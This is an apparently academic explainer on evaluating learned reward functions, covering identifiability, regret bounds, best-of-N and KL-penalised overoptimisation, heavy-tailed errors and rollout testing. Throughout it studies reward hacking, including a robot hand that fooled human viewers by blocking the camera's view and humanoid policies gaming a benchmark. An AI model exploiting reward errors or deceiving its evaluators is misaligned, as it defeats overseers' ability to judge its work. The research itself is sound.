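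Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, in a fixed environment, two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution. Skalse and colleagues state the result for fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount, assuming finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable.

This is because expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is linear in the weights. Each transition's weight is how often the policy makes it, with later visits discounted. Two linear functions rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple comes from scaling and the constant from shaping. Redistribution changes individual rewards without changing any policy's expected return. Skalse shows by counting dimensions that no other change preserves the ordering.

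*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return under the true reward. If all policies are considered, including stochastic ones, two rewards that order policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return. Otherwise, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The disagreement may be small, though, and training may never lead to those policies.

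### What demonstrations and choices leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call a reward *partially identifiable* if several rewards fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. If it will be used only to find a policy, and all the rewards that fit would lead to the same policy, the learner can pick any of them.

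The table gives their results for several kinds of data, assuming the learner knows exactly how people produce the data. "Noisy" means that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, or that their demonstrations follow a similar rule that makes better actions more likely but not certain.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open | Is the policy ordering settled? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | usually not |
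| Noisy demonstrations | shaping, redistribution and unreachable transitions | yes |
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | impossible transitions | yes |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | shaping with one potential for all starting states, and unreachable transitions | yes |
| Error-free choices between clips | scale and impossible transitions, and in some environments more | not always |

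Noisy choices are more informative than error-free ones because how often people make mistakes reveals how much better one result is than another. Suppose a good result is worth 2, a middling one 0.8 and a bad one 0, and the robot must choose between a certain middling result and an even chance of good or bad. The robot should take the gamble, which is worth 1 on average. If the middling result were worth 1.2, the robot should refuse. Error-free choices can't distinguish these two cases, because in both people always choose good over middling and middling over bad. With noisy choices, people choose middling over bad 69% of the time if middling is worth 0.8 and 77% of the time if it is worth 1.2.

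In practice, comparisons between clips also determine less about the reward than this result suggests, because the result depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including single transitions with empty clips. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the choices, so they can't be used to determine that constant, just as comparisons between answers can't determine a reward model's zero point. But here the constant can change the best policy if episodes end at different times.

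The learner also needs correct assumptions about people. Skalse shows that a learner that misjudges only how random a noisy demonstrator is will get the scale of the reward wrong but still order policies correctly. For the standard noisy models he studies, no other mistake about the demonstrator is guaranteed to preserve the ordering.

Some reward error is therefore not due to poor learning. Two learners could extract all the information about the reward in the same noisy demonstrations and still return rewards that differ by a large shaping term. One might have an L1 error of zero and the other an error of 4.75, as at the junction, only because the first happened to return the version that the evaluator uses as the true reward. Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC are designed to ignore this kind of difference.

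### When the environment changes

This defence of the learner holds only while the environment stays the same, because a change can make an existing error in the learned reward affect the robot's behaviour. Suppose the owner resurfaces the path and parcels no longer fall into the puddle. The path's true return rises to 9, but its return drops to 0 under the learned reward that gives 0 for a dry parcel and 45 for a wet one. The robot now drives over the flowers, with a regret of 5.

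Skalse gives the example of a robot that slips as it moves on a grid. If it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and the other gives −1, 3 and −1 respectively. The averages are 1 and 1/3, and the averages for every other direction have the same ratio. The average rewards therefore differ only in scale, and the same behaviour is optimal under both functions. If the robot stops slipping, it gets more reward for going right under the first function and for going left under the second.

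This can happen however small the change is. Skalse proves that if the data leave redistribution open, then for any expected values we choose for the actions whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward produces those values and fits the data perfectly. But a small change requires extreme rewards. If resurfacing reduces the share of wet parcels only from 20% to 19%, a learned reward of −83 for a dry parcel and 377 for a wet one would still send the robot over the flowers. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose those numbers. The theorem shows that such rewards can fit the data, but not that learners tend to find them.

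Redistribution also requires rewards that depend on the next state. A learner could rule it out by giving each action in each state a single reward, here 9 for driving down the path, but that reward would stay at 9 no matter how wet the parcels got.

Scaling and shaping are safer because, as Gleave and colleagues note, they preserve the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount stays the same. If the discount changes, the two halves of the shaping term no longer cancel. With a potential of −1,000 at the left state instead of −10, going left at the junction gives a reward of −899 and then +1,000, which is still a return of 1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89 the return is −9, and the robot goes right, although the true return of going left is still 1.

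Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by learning from behaviour in several environments. An observer who watches the owner carry parcels down both the rough path and the resurfaced one can reject the reward of 0 for dry and 45 for wet, because under that reward the owner should have started walking over the flowers.

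## Where the errors lie and where the policy goes

The learned reward that leaves out the flowers had an L1 error of only 0.06 over the 100 recorded transitions from the garden, because just one of them crossed the flower bed. A robot trained on that reward crosses the flower bed on every trip, so the average error over the transitions it makes is 6. An evaluator who measures the error before training gets 0.06, but the damage depends on the error over the transitions the trained robot makes.

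### From reward error to regret

Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under the learned one. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned reward. The regret of π̂ then splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. So the regret is at most the amount by which the learned reward underestimates the return of π* plus the amount by which it overestimates the return of π̂.

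Suppose that no single error is larger than ε. Then the two returns of any policy differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). Both remaining parts can be this large, so

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

If γ = 0.9 and the learned reward is off by at most 0.1 on every transition, the regret is at most 2, whichever transitions the policy visits. To use this bound, the evaluator has to know the largest error over all possible transitions, which the evaluator cannot establish from a sample.

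To use an average error instead, the evaluator needs to know something about where the policy goes. Let d be the share of its discounted time that a policy spends on each transition, so that the shares add up to 1. The policy's return is its average reward under d, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Its learned and true returns therefore differ by at most its average absolute error under d, multiplied by the same factor. Now let μ be the evaluation distribution, and let the *coverage constant* K be the largest value of d/μ on any transition, for whichever of π* and π̂ makes it larger. Since d is nowhere more than Kμ, the average absolute error under d is at most K times the average under μ, which is the L1 error. So

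regret ≤ 2K·L1/(1 − γ).

If a policy makes a transition that the evaluation distribution leaves out, K is infinite and the L1 error guarantees nothing.

For L2 error, write the average absolute error under d as an average under μ of the ratio d/μ times the absolute error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the root mean square of one factor times the root mean square of the other. The root mean square of the error is the L2 error. The mean square of d/μ under μ equals the plain mean of d/μ under d, which is at most K. So

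regret ≤ 2√K·L2/(1 − γ).

The L2 bound can be looser than the L1 bound despite its square root, because L2 error is never smaller than L1 error. Suppose all the errors have the same size e and lie on a share p of the evaluation distribution. Then K·L1 is Kp·e and √K·L2 is √(Kp)·e. If Kp is below 1, the policy cannot spend all its time where the errors are, and L1 gives the tighter bound. If Kp is above 1, L2 gives a tighter bound than L1, but the largest error gives an even tighter one. The regret bound for the EPIC reward distance also depends on coverage.

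### One bad output in a thousand

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 outputs to a prompt with equal probability. One output has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1. The learned reward equals the true reward for the other 999, the best of which has a reward of 0.5. The L1 error is 1/1,000 = 0.001 and the L2 error is √(1/1,000), about 0.032. An evaluator who checks 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of finding no error. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the one misjudged output, so it gets a true reward of 0 when it could have got 0.5.

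This policy makes one output 1,000 times as likely as before, so K = 1,000. Then K·L1 = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and √K·L2 = √1,000 × √(1/1,000) = 1. Both equal the error on the one output the policy gives.

With a single step, γ has no effect and both bounds limit the regret to 2, four times the actual loss. Half of that 2 accounts for underrating the best output, which this learned reward scores correctly. The remaining 1 is still twice the loss, because an error of just over 0.5 would have been enough to rank the worthless output first.

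### Choosing the best of N samples

The coverage constant depends on the trained policy, so an evaluator can't know it in advance unless something limits how far the policy can move. *Best-of-N sampling* imposes one such limit. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. A larger N means more *optimisation pressure*.

In the example, the system returns the worthless output whenever it is among the N samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. The table's values are for the case where the true rewards of the other 999 outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

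| N | Chance of the worthless output | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The learned reward keeps rising with N, but the true reward peaks at about N = 31 and then falls. This fall is *overoptimisation*.

An output's chance of being among N samples is at most N times its original probability. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* to bound the effect of reward errors. The average error on the returned answer is therefore at most N·L1 and at most √N·L2. At N = 10, the first bound is 0.01, almost exactly the actual average error. At N = 1,000, the bound is 1 and the actual average error is 0.63.

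A small N limits the errors but may miss the best answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for a single prompt. It assumes that the true and learned rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum R_max, and that the evaluator measures the L2 error over the base model's outputs. The system can draw samples from the base model and has access to each sample's learned reward and probability, but not its true reward. The paper compares the system with any target policy, using two measures of how well the base model covers the target. The average coverage C is the ratio of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the base model, averaged over the target's outputs. The uniform coverage C∞ is the largest such ratio, which is the target's coverage constant.

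Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that the regret of best-of-N against the target is at most about

R_max·C/N + √N·L2,

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term is the cost of not drawing a good enough answer and shrinks as N grows. The second is the cost of reward errors, as in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound with K = N. The best choice of N gives a regret of about (R_max·C·L2²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on this dependence on L2 in general. If the uniform coverage is small, the first term becomes R_max·exp(−N/C∞), and a well-chosen N gives about √C∞·L2.

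For comparison, they prove that every method has a regret of at least ¼·√C·L2 in some problem. The difference in exponents matters as the reward model improves. Reducing regret tenfold requires reducing L2 error tenfold if regret is proportional to L2, but about 32-fold if it is proportional to L2^(2/3).

Huang and colleagues also give a method that matches the lower bound up to a constant. It penalises the χ² divergence from the base model, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's average coverage, so the penalty directly limits the coverage term in the bound. Its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of elementary school maths problems, with the small language model Phi-3-Mini. The damage from a large N depended heavily on the reward model. With the smallest of four reward models, taking the best of 8,192 answers reduced accuracy by 5.6%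 compared with ordinary sampling, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, so the theoretical weakness of best-of-N often made little difference in practice.

Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and the second questions the first's use of squared error. Doubling every learned reward changes the L2 error but not which answer best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base-model answers is better, and they judge a policy by how often its answer beats one from the base model. On these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. However, a low disagreement rate does not guarantee low regret in expected reward.

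Too large an N still does harm in their analysis, so they propose drawing many answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M by learned reward. With M = 10 in the example, the system returns the worthless output about 1% of the time, however many samples it draws. The mean true reward of the returned answers is about 0.47, the same as the peak in the table.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning needs a different limit, because it changes the policy itself. The usual one is a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the base policy π₀, the model before this training. For each output, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy π makes it than π₀ does, and average over the outputs of π. The result is zero if the policies are the same and positive otherwise. With a *KL penalty* of weight λ, training maximises

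(mean learned reward under π) − λ·KL(π, π₀).

The best policy for this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(R̂/λ), so a modest reduction in the penalty λ can make a rare mistake the usual output. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the policy produces the worthless one 3% of the time at λ = 0.2, 43% at λ = 0.1 and more than 99% at λ = 0.05.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Measuring it with people would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers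 with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted numbers that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N under the usual formula, so it grows very slowly with N. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using data up to N = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

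Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

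Independent, normally distributed noise, the simplest kind of error, can't explain the measured fall in true reward. If the learned reward is the true reward plus such noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of true reward on average. More noise makes this gain smaller but never negative. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as a few outputs with scores that are far too high.

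*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds similar curves for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these judgements well, but a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence that the score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

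Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they chose the N with the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57%. When they added noise to the labels, log M fitted the smallest model's results slightly better than √(log M) did. Returns to more data therefore almost certainly diminish steeply, but the exact rule is still uncertain.

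Their theory gives a reason for the slow growth. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, the best of m answers is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Squaring the number of comparisons therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The theory also suggests letting the KL divergence grow with log M, because slower growth loses some of the gain and faster growth may lead the policy to overoptimise.

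All this evidence is limited because the gold score comes from another model, so any error that the gold model shares with the smaller ones goes undetected. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but they did not train a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, suppose the learned reward of the base policy's outputs exceeds t with probability 1/t², which is one in a million for t = 1,000. Outputs with a learned reward above 1,000 then average 2,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the base policy, gains about 20 in mean learned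 reward at a KL divergence of only 0.08. A policy whose outputs exceed a million once in every 100,000 also gains about 20, at a divergence of only 0.00015. If the tail were exponential, with probability e^(−t), both policies would gain only about 10, at a divergence of about 10.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high mean learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the base policy in the limit, because such a small divergence cannot change the mean of a light-tailed quantity by much. If instead the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the best policy under a KL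 penalty grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. The larger reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, but its mean reward would rise by less than 0.03.

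This is decent evidence that those two models did not have the problem. It concerns the learned reward, not the error itself, although light tails in one suggest light tails in the other. Kwa and colleagues also think that errors and true rewards are probably not independent in practice, so their reassuring theorem may not apply. It does not cover the example of 1,000 outputs, where the true reward has an upper limit and the only error falls on an output with no true value. The rewards in that example lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be heavy-tailed, but a weak KL penalty still leads to the worthless output almost every time.

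### Measuring error where the policy will go

If the errors that matter are rare under the base policy, an evaluator can look for them somewhere else. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs an expert should label when a cheap automatic judge supplies the reward. They measure regret by the KL-penalised objective, calculated with the true reward, and show that it is at most

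K·Var/(2λ),

where Var is the variance of the reward error over the labelled distribution. The bound uses a variance because adding a constant to every score changes nothing. K is again a coverage constant, but it has to cover the policies trained on every mixture of the learned and true rewards. In the example of 1,000 outputs with λ = 0.2, K is 32 and Var is 0.001, which gives a bound of 0.08. The actual regret is 0.026.

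They propose choosing the labelled distribution that makes K as small as possible in the worst case, assuming that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's. Each output gets a weight proportional to the highest probability that any policy trained on a reward within that distance would give it. In practice, they sample from a model already trained on the judge and favour its less likely outputs.

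Suppose 1,000 bad outputs together make up 1% of what the base model produces. Their true reward is −1, but the judge scores them +1. Every other output correctly gets 0. The mean squared error is only 0.04, but training with λ = 0.1 makes more than 99% of the outputs bad. Suppose an expert then labels ordinary outputs of the base model, and each label corrects the score of that one output. After 180,000 labels, about 165 bad outputs would still have the wrong score, and training would make them 97% of what the model produces. With samples from the new distribution, about 20,000 labels are enough to find every bad output with 95% probability.

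The comparison understates how well ordinary sampling works, because a real reward model can generalise from one labelled mistake to similar ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues also admit that the assumed distance between the judge and the true reward usually cannot be checked. But they report the same pattern in experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, where corrections based on the new samples reduced reward hacking and those based on ordinary outputs did not.

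### Worst cases and typical training

The bounds limit how much harm training can do, but they don't predict what it will usually do. For long answers they are often too loose to be useful. If training doubles the probability of each of the 100 tokens in an answer, the whole answer becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so K is at least 10³⁰. To guarantee a regret below 2, the L2 error would have to be under about 10⁻¹⁵. No reward model is that accurate, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

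One reason for the gap is that the bounds assume the errors line up with the policy in the most harmful way. Errors on different outputs can also cancel in the average return, while L1 and L2 add them up regardless of sign. A second reason is that training rarely reaches the policy that maximises the learned reward. Reinforcement learning usually improves a language model by *policy gradient*, which raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average, in steps proportional to how likely they already are. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified model that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs therefore have almost no effect over a fixed training time. But the probability below which an output counts as sufficiently improbable shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee gives little protection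 in long training runs.

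## Judging a reward by the policy trained on it

Most researchers evaluate a learned reward with what Gleave and colleagues call the *rollout method*. They freeze the reward, train a policy to maximise it, let the policy act in the environment and judge the resulting trajectories, or rollouts. In a benchmark, they score the rollouts with the true reward. Elsewhere, people watch the rollouts and say whether the policy did what they wanted.

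Researchers usually use this method because it measures behaviour, which is what people care about. It can also expose errors that are rare in recorded data, such as the flower-bed error. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze in which a moving point must get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration and expert demonstrations rarely come near that spot, but policies trained on Mirage had a mean true return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

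Language models now often write reward functions as short programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one run of such a system, Eureka, on the task of pressing a button with a simulated robot arm. The language model wrote eight candidate rewards, and Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the reward that produced the best policy, and the language model revised it. Evaluating each reward this way requires a training run, which is practical for a simulated button but much less so for a large language model, where developers often look at ranking accuracy first.

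### Good rewards that fail and bad rewards that pass

The outcome depends on the training algorithm and the environment as well as the reward. With π* and π̂ still the best policies under the true and the learned reward, let π̃ be the policy that training finds. Then

J(π*) − J(π̃) = [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + [J(π̂) − J(π̃)].

The first bracket is the regret of the optimal policy for the learned reward, which doesn't depend on the training algorithm. The second is the effect of imperfect training, which can be positive or negative. The rollout method measures only the sum of the two.

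Suppose the garden robot trains on the true reward, but it tries the flower bed first, earns 4 and stops exploring before it discovers the 10 at the end of the path. Its regret is 5, all of it from training. Another robot trains on the reward that leaves out the flowers, and training ends while it still takes the path 60% of the time. Its expected return is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, so its regret is 2. The reward adds 5 to that regret, and the incomplete training subtracts 3. Comparing the two robots' regrets would therefore rank the wrong reward above the true one.

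Gleave and colleagues call it a *false negative* when a reward matches what people want but the algorithm fails to optimise it. Shaping alone can also change the result of an evaluation. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) added potential shaping to rewards that inverse reinforcement learning had recovered for simulated walking robots. They tuned the potential over 300 rounds of evolutionary search so that new policies would learn quickly. The shaped rewards gave markedly better results than the unshaped ones on all the robots. An evaluator with a fixed training budget would therefore prefer the shaped reward to the original, even though the two are equivalent.

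Training the same algorithm on the true reward is a useful control, because a poor result must then come from the training rather than the reward. The table gives mean true returns in the maze from Gleave and colleagues. Returns closer to zero are better, and each figure for new policies averages nine training runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New policies, same maze | New policies, wall moved |
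|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from numerical labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial inverse RL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With the wall moved, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons did better than policies trained on the true reward. No learned reward can have a better optimal policy than the true reward, so the difference must come from training or from chance.

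A *false positive* is a bad reward that passes because its mistakes don't affect behaviour in the test environment. The learner that ranks three states A, C, B instead of A, B, C passes any test in which it can reach A. Gleave and colleagues also compare two rewards on a small grid, one of which includes a cliff. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best route, through the middle row, so a test without slipping can't distinguish them. If the agent can slip, the best route under the reward with the cliff is along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4.

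A reward chosen for its good rollouts can fail in the same way. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a search over twelve numbers that set an agent's innate drives, which selected the reward whose agents did best at the designer's task. When a free reset action was added to the environment after the search, learning under the selected reward collapsed, and its agents did worse than agents trained on the task alone.

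### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods train the reward and a policy together. The policy produces behaviour, the learner uses it to correct the reward, and the policy trains on the corrected reward. This gives the evaluator a trained policy without any further training. But that policy has trained on a series of rewards, not just the final one, and it mostly visits states where the learner has had a chance to correct mistakes. A new policy starts by acting randomly and may visit other states.

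Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. In the table, the policies trained alongside these rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did about as badly as those trained on Mirage.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. They called the original policy the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*. A synthetic labeller made the comparisons using a hidden true reward, which the researchers also used to score both policies.

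One of their environments is a 20 × 20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the true reward function rewards the agent for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the learner had little data about the other room, and a single neural network sometimes gave very high rewards to states it had hardly seen. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same as before, so an evaluator who looked only at them would have missed the improvement.

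On the grid, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy directly from the learned reward instead of training one. The failures therefore came from the reward and were not false negatives, which can occur when a relearner fails because the reward is hard to optimise.

McKinney and colleagues' other main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied the sampler's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but always collected 2,000 comparisons. More training made the samplers better but the relearners worse, based on 50 relearning runs for each setting. They suggest that a well-trained sampler produces clips almost entirely of good running, so the learner sees few comparisons that would teach a beginner how to improve. Extra sampler training did not have this effect in a simpler 10 × 10 grid. The true rewards in all these tasks were simple, and the researchers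 leave open whether the same causes operate in harder tasks.

Later work found this failure again in inverse reinforcement learning. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) describes an attempt to learn simple rules, such as keeping to a target speed. The learning process produced an agent that followed the rule, but a new agent trained on the final reward did not, even on the same task. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only 0.18.

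Sapora and colleagues saw similar failures on larger simulated robots. New policies for a four-legged robot, Ant, ended with negative returns, and those for three other robots stopped improving below the expert's level. They attribute these failures to newer algorithms, which save computation by training the policy only a little after each change to the reward. Older methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem again each time, so they were effectively testing the reward from scratch. Retraining was much more successful when the researchers kept data from all earlier policies, averaged several rewards and occasionally restarted the policy during reward learning.

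For rewards learned from preferences, the later results are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that new policies for a simulated walker usually did slightly worse than those trained alongside the reward. For a four-legged robot, some new policies did better. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward, and they recommend using the same number. If the number of steps has to match, the reward is reliable only with a particular training procedure, and a successful retraining run doesn't show that a longer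 one would succeed.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward can also work with one algorithm and fail with another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this in hand-written rewards, but the problem also matters for any reward chosen by looking at the rollouts of policies trained on it. In the paper's survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

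The experiments used a small grid game, Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. The true score is the number of steps without hunger. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One reward function gives −0.1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.2 when it is only hungry, 0.5 when it is only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. Over 5,000 training games, agents using this reward spent an average of about 139,000 steps without hunger with one standard algorithm, DDQN, and about 15,000 with another, A2C.

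Booth and colleagues then ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them scored, and repeated the ranking with different training settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a τ of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. When they compared rankings of 107 expert-written rewards across four algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

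These figures probably overstate the problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether a reward is right. The score covers all of training, so a reward gets a low score if the agent learns the correct policy from it slowly. A different discount can change which policy is best, so some of that disagreement does not come from the algorithm. All 107 rewards had passed a check that their best policy was correct in the easier layouts, which may have left few real differences to rank. The study also covers only one game. It is stronger evidence against trusting small differences between rollouts than against the rollout method as a whole.

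A second part of the study tests the method as people use it. Thirty experts each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The layout changed at random between agents. Sixteen experts submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. So experts often missed both kinds of mistake, even though they watched their agents and could revise the reward.

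The natural remedy is to train on each reward in several ways. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) compares rewards using three algorithms, six learning rates and three rates of random exploration, with ten runs of each combination. This takes 540 training runs per reward, which is practical only for small problems. Even within one run, the result depends on which version of the policy is evaluated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to methods like Eureka, and only four clearly helped. One of these was to keep the version of the policy that scored highest during training on the reward it was trained on, instead of the final version.

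### When people judge the policy

Casper and colleagues warn that people who judge the rollouts may make the same mistakes as the people whose labels trained the reward. Suppose the garden owner labels deliveries using a doorbell camera that doesn't show the flower bed. The labels contain no penalty for ruined flowers, and the trained robot drives over the flower bed. The owner then checks the robot on the same camera and sees only that the parcel arrives promptly.

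Casper and colleagues describe a real case in which people watched two-dimensional images of a robot hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because this looked the same as reaching for it. Watching more of the same images would not have exposed the mistake.

Suppose labellers overlook 30% of serious flaws. If new judges overlook the same share independently, only 9% get past both groups, but if they overlook the same flaws, all 30% do. Training can make this worse because it discourages the flaws that labellers notice and may encourage the ones they miss. The flaws left in the trained policy may then be mostly of the kind that people overlook.

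Judges need not work under the same conditions as labellers. An evaluator can bring in different people, give them more time, let them use tools or change the environment. Each of these changes can make the judges' mistakes less dependent on the labellers' mistakes, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Having several people evaluate a policy helps most when they have different information. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model judged videos of trained policies, but some camera angles hid the outcome. People who inspected the videos noticed this, and the researchers rendered the videos again. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that their judgments are right. Two of the researchers rated how far policies had completed their tasks, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other but only 0.58 with the benchmark scores. The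 correlation with the benchmark was 0.78 for a set of robot arm tasks, 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

In one case, the raters were right and exposed a bad reward that the scores had not revealed. Nine humanoid policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

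More time alone may not be enough for people to catch a model's errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check a language model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors.

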